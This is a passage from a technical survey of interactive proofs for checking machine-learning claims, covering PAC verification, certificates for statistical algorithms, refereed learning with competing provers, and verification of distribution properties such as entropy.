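*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) gives a protocol that removes the factor of 2 and uses far fewer samples when ε is small. The class contains the functions that output 1 on a union of at most d intervals and 0 elsewhere. A hospital might use such a function to flag both dangerously low and dangerously high blood values.

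1. The honest prover draws labelled samples and cuts the scale into d/ε pieces, each holding a share ε/d of the patients. It sends the verifier the pieces, with the shares of patients with and without complications in each.
2. The verifier draws its own labelled samples, records the piece and the label for each, and runs an identity tester to check the prover's report.
3. If the report passes, the verifier computes the union of d intervals that has the lowest error rate according to the report, and outputs it.

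The report omits where patients lie within a piece, but this has little effect on how accurately it measures a union's errors. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints. On every piece without an endpoint, the union gives all patients the same answer, so the report determines the union's errors there exactly. At most 2d pieces contain an endpoint, and together they hold a share of at most 2d · ε/d = 2ε of the patients. Using a few times as many pieces brings the resulting error below ε.

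The verifier uses O(√d · log(1/δ) / ε^2.5) samples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000, ignoring constants, compared with 1 million for learning. The honest prover uses about d²/ε⁴ samples, more than a learner would.

In this protocol, the prover supplies a summary of the data and the verifier does the optimization itself, so the prover never proposes a model. The link between verifying a model and checking a distribution extends beyond this protocol. The preprint *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is nearly equivalent to a form of identity testing.

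### How much a prover can save

For every class of VC dimension d, Mutreja and Shafer prove that the verifier needs at least Ω(√d) samples, so a prover can save at most a quadratic factor in d. Their proof takes d inputs to which the class can assign every pattern of labels, draws inputs uniformly from these, and compares two situations:

- Every label is a fresh coin toss, even if the same input comes up again. Every function then errs half the time.
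- Somebody tossed a coin once for each input and wrote the results down. The class contains a function that matches this list and never errs.

The verifier can distinguish the two only after drawing the same input twice. By the birthday paradox, this takes on the order of √d draws when there are d possible inputs, or about 1,200 draws for a million inputs.

A prover can't help, because a cheating prover in the second situation can imitate an honest one from the first. If the verifier never sees the same input twice, it behaves the same way in both. When the labels are coin tosses, every model is as good as the best, so the verifier has to accept some model. It then also accepts that model in the second situation, where the model is wrong about half the time even though a perfect one exists.

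For some classes, the prover barely reduces the amount of data the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one such class from 2d² inputs by randomly choosing functions that each output 1 on exactly half of the inputs. The class has VC dimension O(d · log d), and any two of its functions both output 1 on at most three eighths of the inputs. All labels in the data are 1, so a function errs exactly where it outputs 0.

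If D is uniform on the half of the inputs where some function f₁ outputs 1, then f₁ never errs and every other function in the collection errs at least a quarter of the time. With fewer than about d samples, the verifier probably sees no input twice and can't tell this D from the uniform distribution on a different function f₂'s half, or on all inputs. A cheating prover behaves as if D were uniform on all inputs, where every function in the class errs half the time and the verifier has to accept one of them. But no function has low error on both f₁'s half and f₂'s half. Verification therefore takes Ω(d) samples, which is as many as learning takes, up to a logarithmic factor.

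This result requires the verifier to output a function from the class. Otherwise it could output the constant function 1, which makes no errors on this data. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how many samples verification needs in general when the verifier may output any function.

### A prover that can choose its inputs

The prover may also have a better kind of access than the verifier. For example, a company that owns a laboratory can measure the outcome for any input it chooses, while the verifier only has random labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show how such a prover can help the verifier find the large Fourier coefficients of a function f that takes n bits and outputs 1 or −1.

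For a set T of input positions, the parity χ_T(x) is 1 if an even number of the bits in T are 1, and −1 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient of f at T is

f̂(T) = E[f(x) · χ_T(x)], with x uniformly random.

For example, if f agrees with the parity of bits 2 and 5 on 80% of inputs, the coefficient for those two bits is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Every f is a sum of parities, each weighted by its coefficient. If only a few coefficients are nonzero and we know which ones, we can learn f by estimating those coefficients from random examples.

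The difficult part is finding the large Fourier coefficients of f among 2^n candidates. Researchers widely assume that no efficient algorithm can do this from random examples alone when the labels are noisy. It becomes easy if the algorithm can choose the inputs. If f agrees with χ_T both at x and at x with bit i flipped, the two outputs differ exactly when i belongs to T. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, published in 1989, uses this to find every coefficient of size at least θ.

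In the interactive version, the verifier runs the algorithm and the prover supplies the outputs of f. The verifier plants some inputs whose labels it already knows.

1. The verifier takes m random labelled examples, secretly picks a position i* and flips bit i* in each of them. The bitwise sums of the flipped examples form a set S of up to 2^m inputs. The verifier sends the prover a randomly chosen description of S, which hides both i* and the examples.
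2. For every x in S and every position i, the prover reports the output of f at x with bit i flipped.
3. Flipping bit i* a second time restores the verifier's original examples, so the verifier knows m of the correct answers. It rejects if the prover got any of them wrong.
4. The values of a parity at m suitable inputs in S determine its values on all of S. The verifier tries all 2^m combinations. For each one, it puts a position i into a candidate set if flipping bit i appears to change the output for most x in S. The correct combination yields T.

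A coefficient of size θ means that f agrees with the parity, or with its opposite, on at least ½ + θ/2 of all inputs. The majority vote in step 4 therefore still works if the prover lies about up to θ/4 of the answers for each position. If the prover lies about more than that for some position, the verifier has picked this position as i* with probability 1/n, in which case it catches a lie with probability at least θ/4. One run exposes such a prover with probability at least θ/(4n), so the parties repeat the protocol on the order of n/θ times.

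For n = 784 and θ = 0.1, m is 29. Reducing the error probability to 1/4 takes about 63,000 repetitions, which use 1.8 million of the verifier's examples. The honest prover must report about 420 billion outputs in each repetition, or 2.6 · 10^16 in total. The protocol is efficient only in the sense that these counts grow polynomially with n and 1/θ.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara et al., 2024) reduces the number of examples the verifier needs so that it depends on θ but not on n. To find a parity whose coefficient is within a small constant of the largest one, the verifier needs only a constant number of random examples. Without a prover, it would need a number of queries that grows with n.

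They also give protocols for two other classes. For functions that depend on only k of the n input bits, the verifier needs O(2^k) examples, or about a thousand for k = 10, however large n is. For constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates, both parties need more than polynomial time, though far less than exponential. The guaranteed error rate may also exceed the best possible rate by a factor that grows with a power of log(n). At n = 784, a factor of log₂(n), about 10, would raise the guaranteed error rate to 50% if the best possible rate were 5%, making the guarantee no better than guessing.

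These Fourier-based results assume uniformly random inputs. A uniformly random image of 784 black and white pixels looks like static, so the protocols don't verify a classifier's performance on real scans. The interactive proof of Goldwasser and colleagues also requires every label to be a fixed function of the input.

### Verifying what an algorithm would have found

Practical training rarely comes with a guarantee that it finds the best model in a class, so an honest vendor may be unable to prove near-optimality. Mutreja and Shafer propose a weaker claim, that the model is at most ε worse than what a named algorithm would produce on average:

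L_D(h) ≤ E[L_D(h_A)] + ε,

where h_A is the output of algorithm A. They study algorithms that learn about D only through statistical queries. Each query asks for the average of some function over D, and the algorithm receives an answer that is accurate to within λ. Gradient descent, the basis of most neural-network training, has this form, because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over the data.

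In this protocol, the verifier runs the algorithm itself and passes each batch of queries to the prover. To check the answers, it divides the inputs into cells on which every query in the batch is constant, then runs an identity tester on the cells. With at most s cells per batch, the verifier needs about √s/λ² + 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Without a prover, answering a batch that includes the probability of every union of s cells takes on the order of s/λ² samples.

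However, the number of cells grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no queries can split the inputs into about a million cells, and the gradient of a large network may put nearly every input in its own cell.

Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, a preprint, avoid this by checking the answers individually. They also eliminate the conversation. The learner publishes a model together with a certificate, which lists the answers to all k queries, and anyone can check it later:

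1. The user runs the algorithm, taking each answer from the certificate.
2. This produces the complete list of k queries, and a model that should match the published one.
3. The user estimates all k averages from a single sample of their own data and rejects if any listed answer is too far off.

A learner has to choose each query after seeing the previous answers, so if it keeps using the same sample, its later queries may overfit to that sample. The best known methods for answering k such adaptive queries take about √k/λ² samples, which is essentially optimal. But the user's queries are all fixed before the user draws a sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each, and O(log(k)/λ²) samples are enough.

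For a million queries with λ = 0.01, 88,000 samples keep all of the user's estimates within λ with 95% probability. A single query already takes 18,400. The learner needs on the order of 10 million, and the certificate is smaller than a megabyte. (The sample has to be fresh. If a vendor can revise a rejected certificate and the user checks it again on the same data, the problem of adaptive queries returns.)

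The user's data may come from a different distribution than the learner's. For example, a hospital might check the certificate of a model that the learner trained on patients elsewhere. If the certificate passes, the listed answers are accurate for the hospital's own patients too, so the algorithm could have produced the same model from their data. Ngo and Kim call this universal soundness. Their completeness guarantee ensures acceptance only if the two distributions are the same, so a hospital with different patients may reject a model that would have worked well for them. The hospital can also use a few additional samples to run the check under differential privacy, which limits what the verdict reveals about any one patient.

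Randomized algorithms are harder to certify because a dishonest learner could try many random seeds and publish the most favourable run. Ngo and Kim handle algorithms that draw fresh randomness a constant number of times. Their proof assumes that a cryptographic hash function behaves like a perfectly random function and that the prover has limited computing power.

The certificates reduce the number of samples the user needs but not the computation, because the user has to rerun the whole algorithm. Ngo and Kim show that this is partly unavoidable when verifying near-optimality in a class. A verifier can check k statistical queries in one batch with O(log(k)/λ²) samples, but Mutreja and Shafer proved that the verifier needs at least about √d samples. If λ is about equal to a constant ε, then log(k) must be at least of order √d, so the verifier must check 2^(Ω(√d)) queries. The bound covers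 a broad class of protocols in which the prover sees the verifier's queries.

### The distance to modern networks

The table summarizes the main protocols, without constants, logarithmic factors or the dependence on δ.

| Claim | Verifier's access | Verifier's cost | Honest prover's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership in a class, with N possible inputs (Aaronson and colleagues) | Queries and samples | √N queries, samples and bits | Polynomial in N, reads the whole table |
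| Within a factor of 2 of the best, d thresholds (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Labelled samples | √d/ε⁶ | d³/ε⁴ samples |
| Close to the best union of d intervals (Mutreja and Shafer) | Labelled samples | √d/ε^2.5 | d²/ε⁴ samples |
| All Fourier coefficients of size θ (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random examples | n/θ | n³/θ⁵ queries |
| The same (Gur and colleagues) | Random examples | Polynomial in 1/θ | Polynomial in n/θ, queries |
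| As good as an algorithm with k adaptive queries (Ngo and Kim) | Samples | log(k)/λ², and rerunning the algorithm | √k/λ² samples |

Thresholds, intervals and small sets of parities are much simpler than the functions modern networks compute. The protocol for intervals works because a moderate number of pieces captures everything relevant about the data. Nobody knows a similarly short summary for the class of all networks with a given architecture.

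Protocols for arbitrary classes exist if the honest prover can do unlimited computation. One approach is to prove empirical optimality, meaning that no function in the class makes fewer errors on a particular sample. On a sample of order d/ε², every function's observed error rate is probably within ε/2 of its true one, so the function that does best on the sample has a true error rate within ε of the lowest in the class. Because the sample is a fixed list that both parties know, the sum-check protocol can help prove empirical optimality if the functions in the class have short descriptions and are easy to compute.

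The verifier then needs as many samples as a learner would, but it doesn't have to search for the best model. The honest prover may have to consider every setting of the weights, and 100 8-bit weights have 2^800 settings.

Gur and colleagues prove that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover is unlimited. They take this as a sign that the model becomes trivial without a limit on the prover. This is because, as Goldwasser and colleagues remark, if a fixed function determines every label, the prover can send that function and the verifier can test it on a few examples. The √d lower bound doesn't apply because its proof relies on labels that may differ when the same input is drawn again. This protocol is useless for the hospital because nobody can write down a function that perfectly predicts complications.

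A more practical method, which Goldwasser and colleagues call query delegation, applies when unlabelled inputs are easy to collect. The prover labels the inputs, and the verifier trains the model on them. To check the prover's labels, the verifier labels some of the inputs itself beforehand, without revealing which ones. If 1% of the prover's labels are false, 300 of these checks will detect this with 95% probability. A buyer could train a neural network this way with far fewer labels of its own. But the result is close to the best in the class only if the training algorithm finds the network that best fits the labels, which is NP-hard even for very small networks.

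A verifier can also delegate questions about the training data and spot-check the results. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies PAC verification to estimates of how individual training examples influence a model. The prover performs most of the evaluations, so the verifier performs about 1/ε² instead of about 1/ε³. Ignoring constants, that is 100 evaluations instead of 1,000 at ε = 0.1.

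Certificates for statistical algorithms come closest to covering how developers train networks, but they are impractical for large networks. Training a network with a billion weights for 100,000 steps involves 10^14 queries, one for each weight at each step. With λ = 0.01, the user needs only about 180,000 samples, but the certificate takes up about 80 terabytes, and the user has to compute the gradient on every sample at each step.

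The precision is also too low. An error of 0.01 in each of a billion coordinates can produce an error vector of length 316, while developers often cap the gradient's length at 1. Limiting the possible error to a tenth of that cap would require a λ about 3,000 times smaller and about 10 million times as many samples.

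## Choosing between two models with two competing provers

A buyer who has narrowed the choice to two models only needs to know which is better, not how either compares with the best model in a large class. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025, preprint) shows that a verifier can make this choice very precisely with the help of two provers if at least one is honest, even without knowing which one. The provers might be the developers of the two models.

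Since 1988, theorists have studied how a weak verifier can judge between two strong, competing provers, mostly for checking outsourced computations. The verifier in those protocols must read the whole program and its input, but here it can only query the models.

### The guarantee and the access it assumes

Call the models A and B. Both take inputs of d bits, and a function f, the ground truth, gives the correct output for each input. The loss of a model h is

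L_D(h) = E[ℓ(f(x), h(x))], with x drawn from D,

where ℓ measures the distance between two outputs. For a classifier, ℓ is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they agree, so the loss is the error rate. A protocol is an (α, η, β)-refereed learning protocol if the verifier outputs a model h with

L_D(h) ≤ α · min(L_D(A), L_D(B)) + η

with probability at least 1 − β, whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does. The verifier always picks a model and never rejects. Since one prover is honest by assumption, this single condition replaces completeness and soundness.

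In the main protocol, all parties can query both models and look up the exact probability of any input under D. The verifier can also query the ground truth, and in one version the provers can too.

### Why small differences are expensive

Suppose the two classifiers disagree on one input in a million. Where they disagree, A is wrong a third of the time and B is wrong the rest of the time. If they make no other errors, B's error rate is twice A's, but a random sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of including no input on which they disagree.

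An unaided verifier needs fewer labels if it runs both models on random inputs and labels only those on which they differ. Inputs on which the models agree don't help it choose. About 25 labeled inputs are enough to pick A with 96% probability, but finding them takes about 25 million random inputs and 50 million model runs.

(If both models are also wrong on the same 5% of inputs, this method still picks A just as often. But B's error rate is then less than 0.001% higher than A's, in relative terms, and few buyers would care.)

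With two provers, the verifier needs only a single label of its own:

1. The verifier sends the inputs to both provers, and each returns the correct outputs.
2. Where the provers agree, the verifier uses their answer, which must be right because one of them is honest.
3. The first time they disagree, the verifier looks up the correct output itself. It then ignores the prover that was wrong and relies on the other for the rest of the protocol.

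The table compares this with using one prover and using none. It assumes ε is at most 1 and omits constants and the dependence on β. The single prover is the one from query delegation, where the verifier checks the prover's labels against a few of its own.

| Guarantee | Provers | Inputs the verifier draws | Ground-truth queries by the verifier | Ground-truth queries by each honest prover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
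| Within η | none | 1/η² | 1/η² | – |
| Within η | one | 1/η² | 1/η | 1/η² |
| Within η | two | 1/η² | 1 | 1/η² |
| Within a factor 1 + ε, plus η | none | 1/(ε²η) | 1/ε² | – |
| Within a factor 1 + ε, plus η | two | 1/(ε²η) | 1 | 1/ε² |

In every row, the number of inputs grows without limit as η approaches 0. To choose within a factor of 1 + ε with no additive error, the verifier must sample directly from the inputs on which the models disagree.

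### Sampling from the disagreements

Let S be the set of inputs on which A and B differ, and p its probability under D. With only two possible outputs, exactly one model is wrong on each input in S. Suppose A is wrong on a share a of S, and B's loss is more than 1 + ε times A's. Errors outside S are common to both models, so they cancel in the difference between the losses:

p · (1 − 2a) = L_D(B) − L_D(A) > ε · L_D(A) ≥ ε · p · a.

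Hence a < 1/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1, A is wrong on less than 47.6% of S and B on more than 52.4%. So the verifier can tell which model is better using a number of samples from S that depends on ε but not on how rare the disagreements are. With the constants in the preprint and β = 0.05, it needs about 430 samples for ε = 1 and 21,000 for ε = 0.1.

The verifier can't rely on a prover to supply random members of S, because a dishonest prover would pick inputs that favour its own model. Canetti and colleagues solve this by having the verifier first establish the size of S. An example with eight equally likely inputs shows how.

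| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models differ on inputs 2, 5 and 6. A errs only on 6, and B errs on 2 and 5. B's developer is dishonest and wants the verifier to see only input 6, so it claims that S has one member.

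1. B's developer has to split its count between the two halves of the list. It claims 0 for inputs 0–3 and 1 for inputs 4–7.
2. A's developer points to a half with a false count, here inputs 0–3.
3. B's developer splits this 0 into 0 for inputs 0–1 and 0 for inputs 2–3. A's developer points to inputs 2–3, and after one more split to input 2.
4. The verifier runs both models on input 2. They disagree, so the count for this input is 1, not 0, and the verifier rejects the claim.

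The developers then swap roles. A's developer claims that S has three members and splits that count correctly every time, so the last check succeeds whichever part B's developer picks. The verifier now knows that the claim is true.

If a total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must also be false, so the honest prover can always point to a false half. In the descent protocol for averages, the verifier picks halves at random and often misses a small lie. Here the honest prover guides the verifier's choices, so the verifier always catches a false count, even one that is off by one.

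Next, the verifier draws a random number from 1 to 3, say 2, and asks both developers for the second member of S. A's developer names 5 and B's developer names 6. Both inputs are in S, so the verifier uses the counting protocol again to find how many members come before each. One member comes before 5, so 5 is correct. Two come before 6, so it is the third member and the verifier rejects it.

The verifier now has a uniformly random member of S. It obtains the correct output for input 5 and finds that A is right and B is wrong. After 25 such draws, it picks A with about 96% probability, just as in the one-in-a-million case.

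When the inputs are not equally likely, the verifier draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the provers name the input at which the running total of the probabilities passes that number. The counting protocol also works for sums of probabilities, so the verifier can check this answer the same way.

### The high-precision result

For classifiers, the protocol achieves a factor of 1 + ε with no additive error, for every ε > 0 and every β > 0. The verifier makes O((1 + 1/ε²) · log(1/β)) queries to the ground truth. If the provers can query the ground truth too, the verifier needs only one query in the entire protocol, which may be to the ground truth, one of the models or the table of probabilities. For a fixed β, communication and the verifier's running time are (1 + 1/ε²) · poly(d), up to logarithmic factors. They also grow with the number of bits needed to write down a probability.

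The buyer can also use the protocol to choose among more than two models by running a knockout tournament. With eight candidates, the winner after three rounds is within a factor of (1 + ε)³ of the best, and the error probability is at most 3β.

The guarantee is weaker when some errors are worse than others. One patient for whom A predicts a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.9 can add more loss than many for whom B is slightly off, and a uniform sample from S would probably miss that patient. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample each input with probability proportional to D(x) · ℓ(A(x), B(x)), which favours inputs on which the models differ widely. For each sampled input, the verifier computes A's share of the two models' combined loss, and it picks A if the average share is below one half.

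Let μ be the expected distance between the two models' outputs. By the triangle inequality, A's average share is at most L_D(A)/μ, and μ is at least L_D(B) − L_D(A). If B's loss is more than 3 + ε times A's, A's average share is below 1/(2 + ε), so the verifier probably picks A. If B's loss is only twice A's, this argument gives no guarantee.

*Refereed Learning* claims in its abstract that a verifier with a single prover would need the ground truth at almost every input to do as well as one with two provers. The preprint has no separate theorem for this, and the claim seems too strong for classifiers that the verifier can query. The verifier could find S itself by running both models on every input, then look up the ground truth for only a sample from S.

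But a single prover can't spare the verifier this search. Suppose the prover reveals one input on which A is wrong and claims that the models agree everywhere else. If that is true, B is perfect and the verifier has to pick it. But if the prover has hidden two inputs on which B is wrong, B is wrong on twice as many inputs as A. As with any hidden failure, the verifier can expect to find those two inputs only by querying a large share of all inputs.

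### What the parties cannot do without

Canetti and colleagues prove that the verifier must be able to choose the inputs on which it queries the ground truth. Suppose model A always outputs 0, and model B outputs 0 on every input except x*, which has probability η. The ground truth equals one of the two models, and each developer claims that its own model is perfect. Only the correct output for x* shows which developer is right. A verifier that receives labelled inputs at random needs on the order of 1/η of them, even if it knows both models and the distribution.

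The verifier must also be able to look up probabilities. If A errs only on one input and B only on another, the better model is the one whose bad input is less likely. When one of these inputs has probability η and the other never occurs, a verifier that can only sample from D again needs on the order of 1/η samples.

The need to look up probabilities excludes most real data. Canetti and colleagues mention medical imaging as an application where tiny differences in loss matter, but nobody can look up the probability of a particular scan. For scans, a verifier can still use the protocols that allow an additive error η. Generating the data from random seeds avoids the problem in principle, because each R-bit seed has probability 2^(−R), but the provers may then have to search all 2^R seeds.

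Honest provers that know nothing about the models in advance must run both models on every input to find S. For 40-bit loan applications, that is about 1.1 trillion inputs, or 18 minutes per model at a billion runs per second. For 64 bits, it again takes centuries. No general protocol can avoid this search, because if A and B each output 1 on only one input, chosen at random, and the ground truth equals one of the models, finding out which one requires querying one of those two inputs.

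Giving everyone the models' code doesn't help in general, because a fast protocol would solve 3-SAT:

1. Take a formula φ and let A output 1 when φ holds and the first variable is true.
2. Let B output 1 when φ holds and the first variable is false.
3. Toss a coin to decide which model is the ground truth, then run the protocol.

If some assignment satisfies φ, the models differ and exactly one has zero loss, so the verifier must pick that one with probability at least 2/3. If no assignment does, both models always output 0 and the verifier's choice matches the coin half the time. Repeating this a few times distinguishes the two cases. The argument works for every factor α because α times zero is zero. Unless 3-SAT is much easier than theorists believe, either the verifier or the provers need exponential time in the worst case.

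The provers can be efficient for special models. If each model depends on only j of the d input bits and the provers know which ones, they need to try only the 2^(2j) settings of these bits, about a million for j = 10. An unaided verifier needs at least on the order of 2^j queries, so the provers do more work than they save the verifier.

### When one of two provers is honest

An honest prover follows the whole protocol, so it must be truthful and have enough computing power to find S. A developer who is truthful but hasn't found inputs 2 and 5 can't contradict a rival who hides them.

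Of two rival developers, the one with the better model has a good reason to report honestly, because accurate counts, samples and labels favour it, and to expose its rival's lies. This holds only if it believes its model is better and cares more about winning than about what the comparison might reveal. If both models contain the same embarrassing flaw, neither developer gains by pointing it out.

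Canetti and colleagues say their guarantees appear to hold even when both provers are strategic, as long as the provers have opposing goals. They don't prove this, but they cite as evidence an older protocol for outsourced computation that competing agents use commercially. They suggest large rewards for a prover whose proposal the verifier adopts and who exposes the other's contradictions, and harsh penalties for a prover caught in a contradiction.

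If the provers collude, the guarantee no longer holds. In the example, both developers could claim that S contains only input 6, and the verifier would pick B without seeing a contradiction. In the one-query version, they could also agree on false labels, and the verifier would never use its query.

The verifier can protect itself against false labels with hidden checks like those in query delegation, which Gur and colleagues also use with a single prover. But these checks require most of the labelling that the second prover was supposed to save. They also don't reveal members of S that both provers leave out, which the verifier could find only by searching itself.

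In classical multi-prover proofs, both provers may lie, but they must not communicate during the protocol. Refereed learning assumes that one prover is honest but allows communication, and a dishonest prover may hear everything the honest one tells the verifier. The verifier can't test either assumption. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes that some trust is always necessary in practice, because a verifier can't check that two provers are independent.

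Adding more provers makes it more likely that at least one is honest. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a way to settle disputes about blockchain computations that lets one honest participant win against any number of dishonest ones. For labels, the two-prover protocol is simple to extend. Each time the provers disagree, the verifier looks up the correct output and drops every prover who was wrong, so n provers require at most n − 1 queries.

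Honest mistakes can do as much damage as lies, because if both developers took their labels from the same faulty source, they agree on the wrong answers and the verifier never checks them. In the one-in-a-million case, A is wrong on a third of S and B on two thirds. B would look better than A if just over a sixth of S had wrong labels, all on inputs where A is right. That is about one wrong label in six million inputs, and inputs on which two good models disagree are probably among the hardest to label.

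If the provers make different mistakes, the one-query rule can eliminate the more reliable prover. A careful developer who mislabels one image may lose the first dispute, and the verifier then believes a dishonest rival about every other image. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the ground truth gives one fixed answer per input and that the honest prover always reports it. When people supply the labels, it would be safer to check several disputed inputs before eliminating either prover.

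## Verifying properties of a whole distribution

A verifier can estimate an error rate or compare two models by scoring outputs one at a time. Some claims can't be checked this way because they concern the whole distribution of a generator's outputs or a dataset's entries. For example, a developer may claim that its story generator rarely repeats itself, or that its synthetic patient records follow the same distribution as real ones.

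Entropy, a common measure of diversity, shows the difficulty. For a distribution D over N outcomes it is

H(D) = Σ D(x) · log₂(1/D(x)), summed over all outcomes x.

If all N outcomes are equally likely, the entropy H(D) is log₂(N), which is about 19.9 bits for a million outcomes. Otherwise it is lower. Entropy is the average of the score log₂(1/D(x)), but the verifier can't directly use the protocols for averages, because it would need to know the probability D(x) to score an outcome x, and it only has samples.

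### Sending the whole distribution

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) defines the model that later work uses. The verifier can draw independent samples from the distribution D but can't look up probabilities. The prover knows D completely. A property is a set of distributions, such as all those with an entropy of 19 bits, and D is far from the property if its total variation distance from every distribution in the set is more than ε. Completeness and soundness are as in other proofs of proximity, with error probabilities of at most 1/3.

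In their general protocol, the prover sends a single message, a list Q of all N probabilities, rounded to multiples of about 1/N. The verifier checks that Q has the property, which takes no samples, and then runs an identity tester to check that its samples could come from Q, which takes O(√N/ε²) samples. The protocol works for every property, but the list is far too long if N is large. For a trillion outcomes, it takes up several terabytes.

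Without a prover, many properties need far more samples. Several of these are label-invariant, meaning that they do not change when the outcomes are renamed. Estimating the entropy, the support size (the number of outcomes that can occur) or the distance from the uniform distribution takes Θ(N/log N) samples at a fixed precision. For the support size, this assumes that every possible outcome has probability at least 1/N, because no sample of reasonable size would reveal rarer ones. Ignoring constants, N/log N is about 36 billion samples for a trillion outcomes, while √N is a million.

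### Asking for the probability of each sample

Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, reduce the communication to about √N as well, for every label-invariant property. In outline, the protocol works like this:

1. The verifier draws about √N samples and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover states the probability of each sampled outcome, rounded to a coarse scale.
3. The verifier groups the outcomes by stated probability and counts how often they turn up again in a second set of samples, which it keeps secret.
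4. The verifier checks that the outcomes in each group really have about the same probability.
5. From the groups, the verifier computes the entropy or whatever else the claim is about.

Suppose a developer claims that its generator, which has at most a million possible stories, produces 500,000 of them with equal probability, 2 in a million each. If each set contains 5,000 samples, there are 25 million pairs with one sample from each set, and about 50 of them should match. If the generator produces only 100,000 stories, about 250 pairs match. The developer can't adjust its statements to fit because it never sees the second set.

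The verifier can't catch every lie by counting matches. Suppose half of the generator's output consists of stories that each have a probability of 1 in a million, and the other half of stories that each have a probability of 3 in a million. A randomly drawn story then has an average probability of 2 in a million, so the verifier again expects 50 matches. But the generator has about 667,000 possible stories, a third more than the developer claims, and its entropy is 19.1 bits instead of 18.9.

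This lie understates the entropy. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log₂(1/D(x)) is at least log₂(1/m), where m is the average of D(x), with equality only if all the probabilities are the same. So a prover that passes the count but hides unequal probabilities always claims too little entropy. In step 4, the verifier therefore only needs to confirm that the entropy of each group is no higher than stated, and interaction makes such upper bounds much easier to verify.

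A classical way to do this is for the verifier to draw 100 samples, send the prover only a random 1,900-bit fingerprint of the whole list, and ask the prover to name the list. If there are 500,000 equally likely stories, there are about 2^1893 possible lists, so the fingerprint identifies the right one more than 99% of the time. If the entropy is 19.1 bits, there are about 2^1914 typical lists, so thousands of them share each fingerprint and the prover will almost certainly guess wrong.

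Searching 2^1893 lists is impossible. The honest prover in the 2022 protocol also has a running time that grows faster than any polynomial in N. Herman and Rothblum reduced it to polynomial time in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (2023).

The verified groups form a histogram of how many outcomes have roughly each probability. A label-invariant property depends only on this histogram, which is short because the scale has few steps. The verifier's running time is also about √N, provided it can quickly decide from the histogram whether the distribution is close to the property. The protocol is tolerant and takes two messages. The resources it uses also all grow with a power of 1/g, where g is the tolerance gap. This power is large enough that the protocol may save resources only when N is very large.

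The prover must not know which samples are in the second set, or which list is behind the fingerprint. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier reveals all its coin tosses and the prover never learns anything about the samples. Chiesa and Gur prove that these protocols can save much less, because the number of samples times the number of bits communicated must be at least of the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. With hidden coins, they describe a property that takes a constant number of samples and O(log N) bits to verify, although testing it alone takes about √N samples. The best public-coin protocol for label-invariant properties, from Herman's *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (2024), uses about N^(2/3) samples and counts triple matches as well as pairs. In the example, unequal probabilities raise the expected number of triples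 by 25%, but with sets of 5,000 samples that number is below one in either case.

### Properties that depend on the labels

Other claims depend on which outcomes are likely, not only on how many. For example, a hospital may claim that the risk recorded in its data never falls with age. A histogram of probabilities doesn't help verify such a claim. Protocols from 2024 cover many properties of this kind and are sound against any prover, but for N possible outcomes they take about N^(1−α) samples, for some α below 0.1. For a trillion outcomes, this is more than 60 billion samples.

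Herman and Rothblum (ICLR 2025), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, return to about √N by weakening the soundness guarantee. Their protocol is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, and it assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist. These functions shorten their input, but nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The protocol works for any property where a polynomial-time algorithm, given a complete list of probabilities, can approximate the list's distance from the property.

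The prover again settles on a list Q of all N probabilities, but sends only a short commitment to it. To compute the commitment, it builds a tree with one leaf per outcome. Each node higher up stores the sum of the two probabilities below it and a hash of the labels of those two nodes. The commitment is the label of the root. Here is the tree for four outcomes, without the hashes:

| Level | Probabilities |
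| --- | --- |
| Root | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Leaves | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 |

To reveal the probability of the third outcome, the prover sends the labels along the path from the root to that leaf, together with the labels of the neighbouring nodes. The verifier recomputes the hashes and checks that 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The hashes prevent the prover from changing its answers later, and the sums ensure that the answers belong to a real probability distribution. Without the sum checks, a prover could give a plausible probability for each outcome the verifier asks about, even if all N probabilities added up to much more than 1. For a trillion outcomes, the path has only 40 steps.

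The verifier then uses the commitment in two ways:

- It runs the identity tester on its own samples and asks the prover to reveal whatever probabilities the tester needs. If the tester accepts, Q is close to D.
- The two parties run a proof of proximity for the statement that Q has the property. For this they treat Q as a long string in which each outcome appears in proportion to its probability. The tree above gives 1111233344. To look up the eighth symbol, the verifier asks for the first outcome at which the running total of the probabilities reaches 0.8, which is outcome 3.

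The protocol takes four messages and about √N/g² samples. Communication and the verifier's running time are of the same order, apart from a factor that depends on the strength of the hash function. The honest prover needs about N samples and polynomial time, but it may still be slow because the second part of the protocol relies on probabilistically checkable proofs, which take a lot of computation to produce. A simpler version for label-invariant properties avoids these proofs.

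The same method can confirm that a training algorithm found a nearly optimal model for a dataset of N labelled examples. The verifier draws only about √N/ε² examples. However, the algorithm must find the best model in polynomial time, which rules out neural networks in general.

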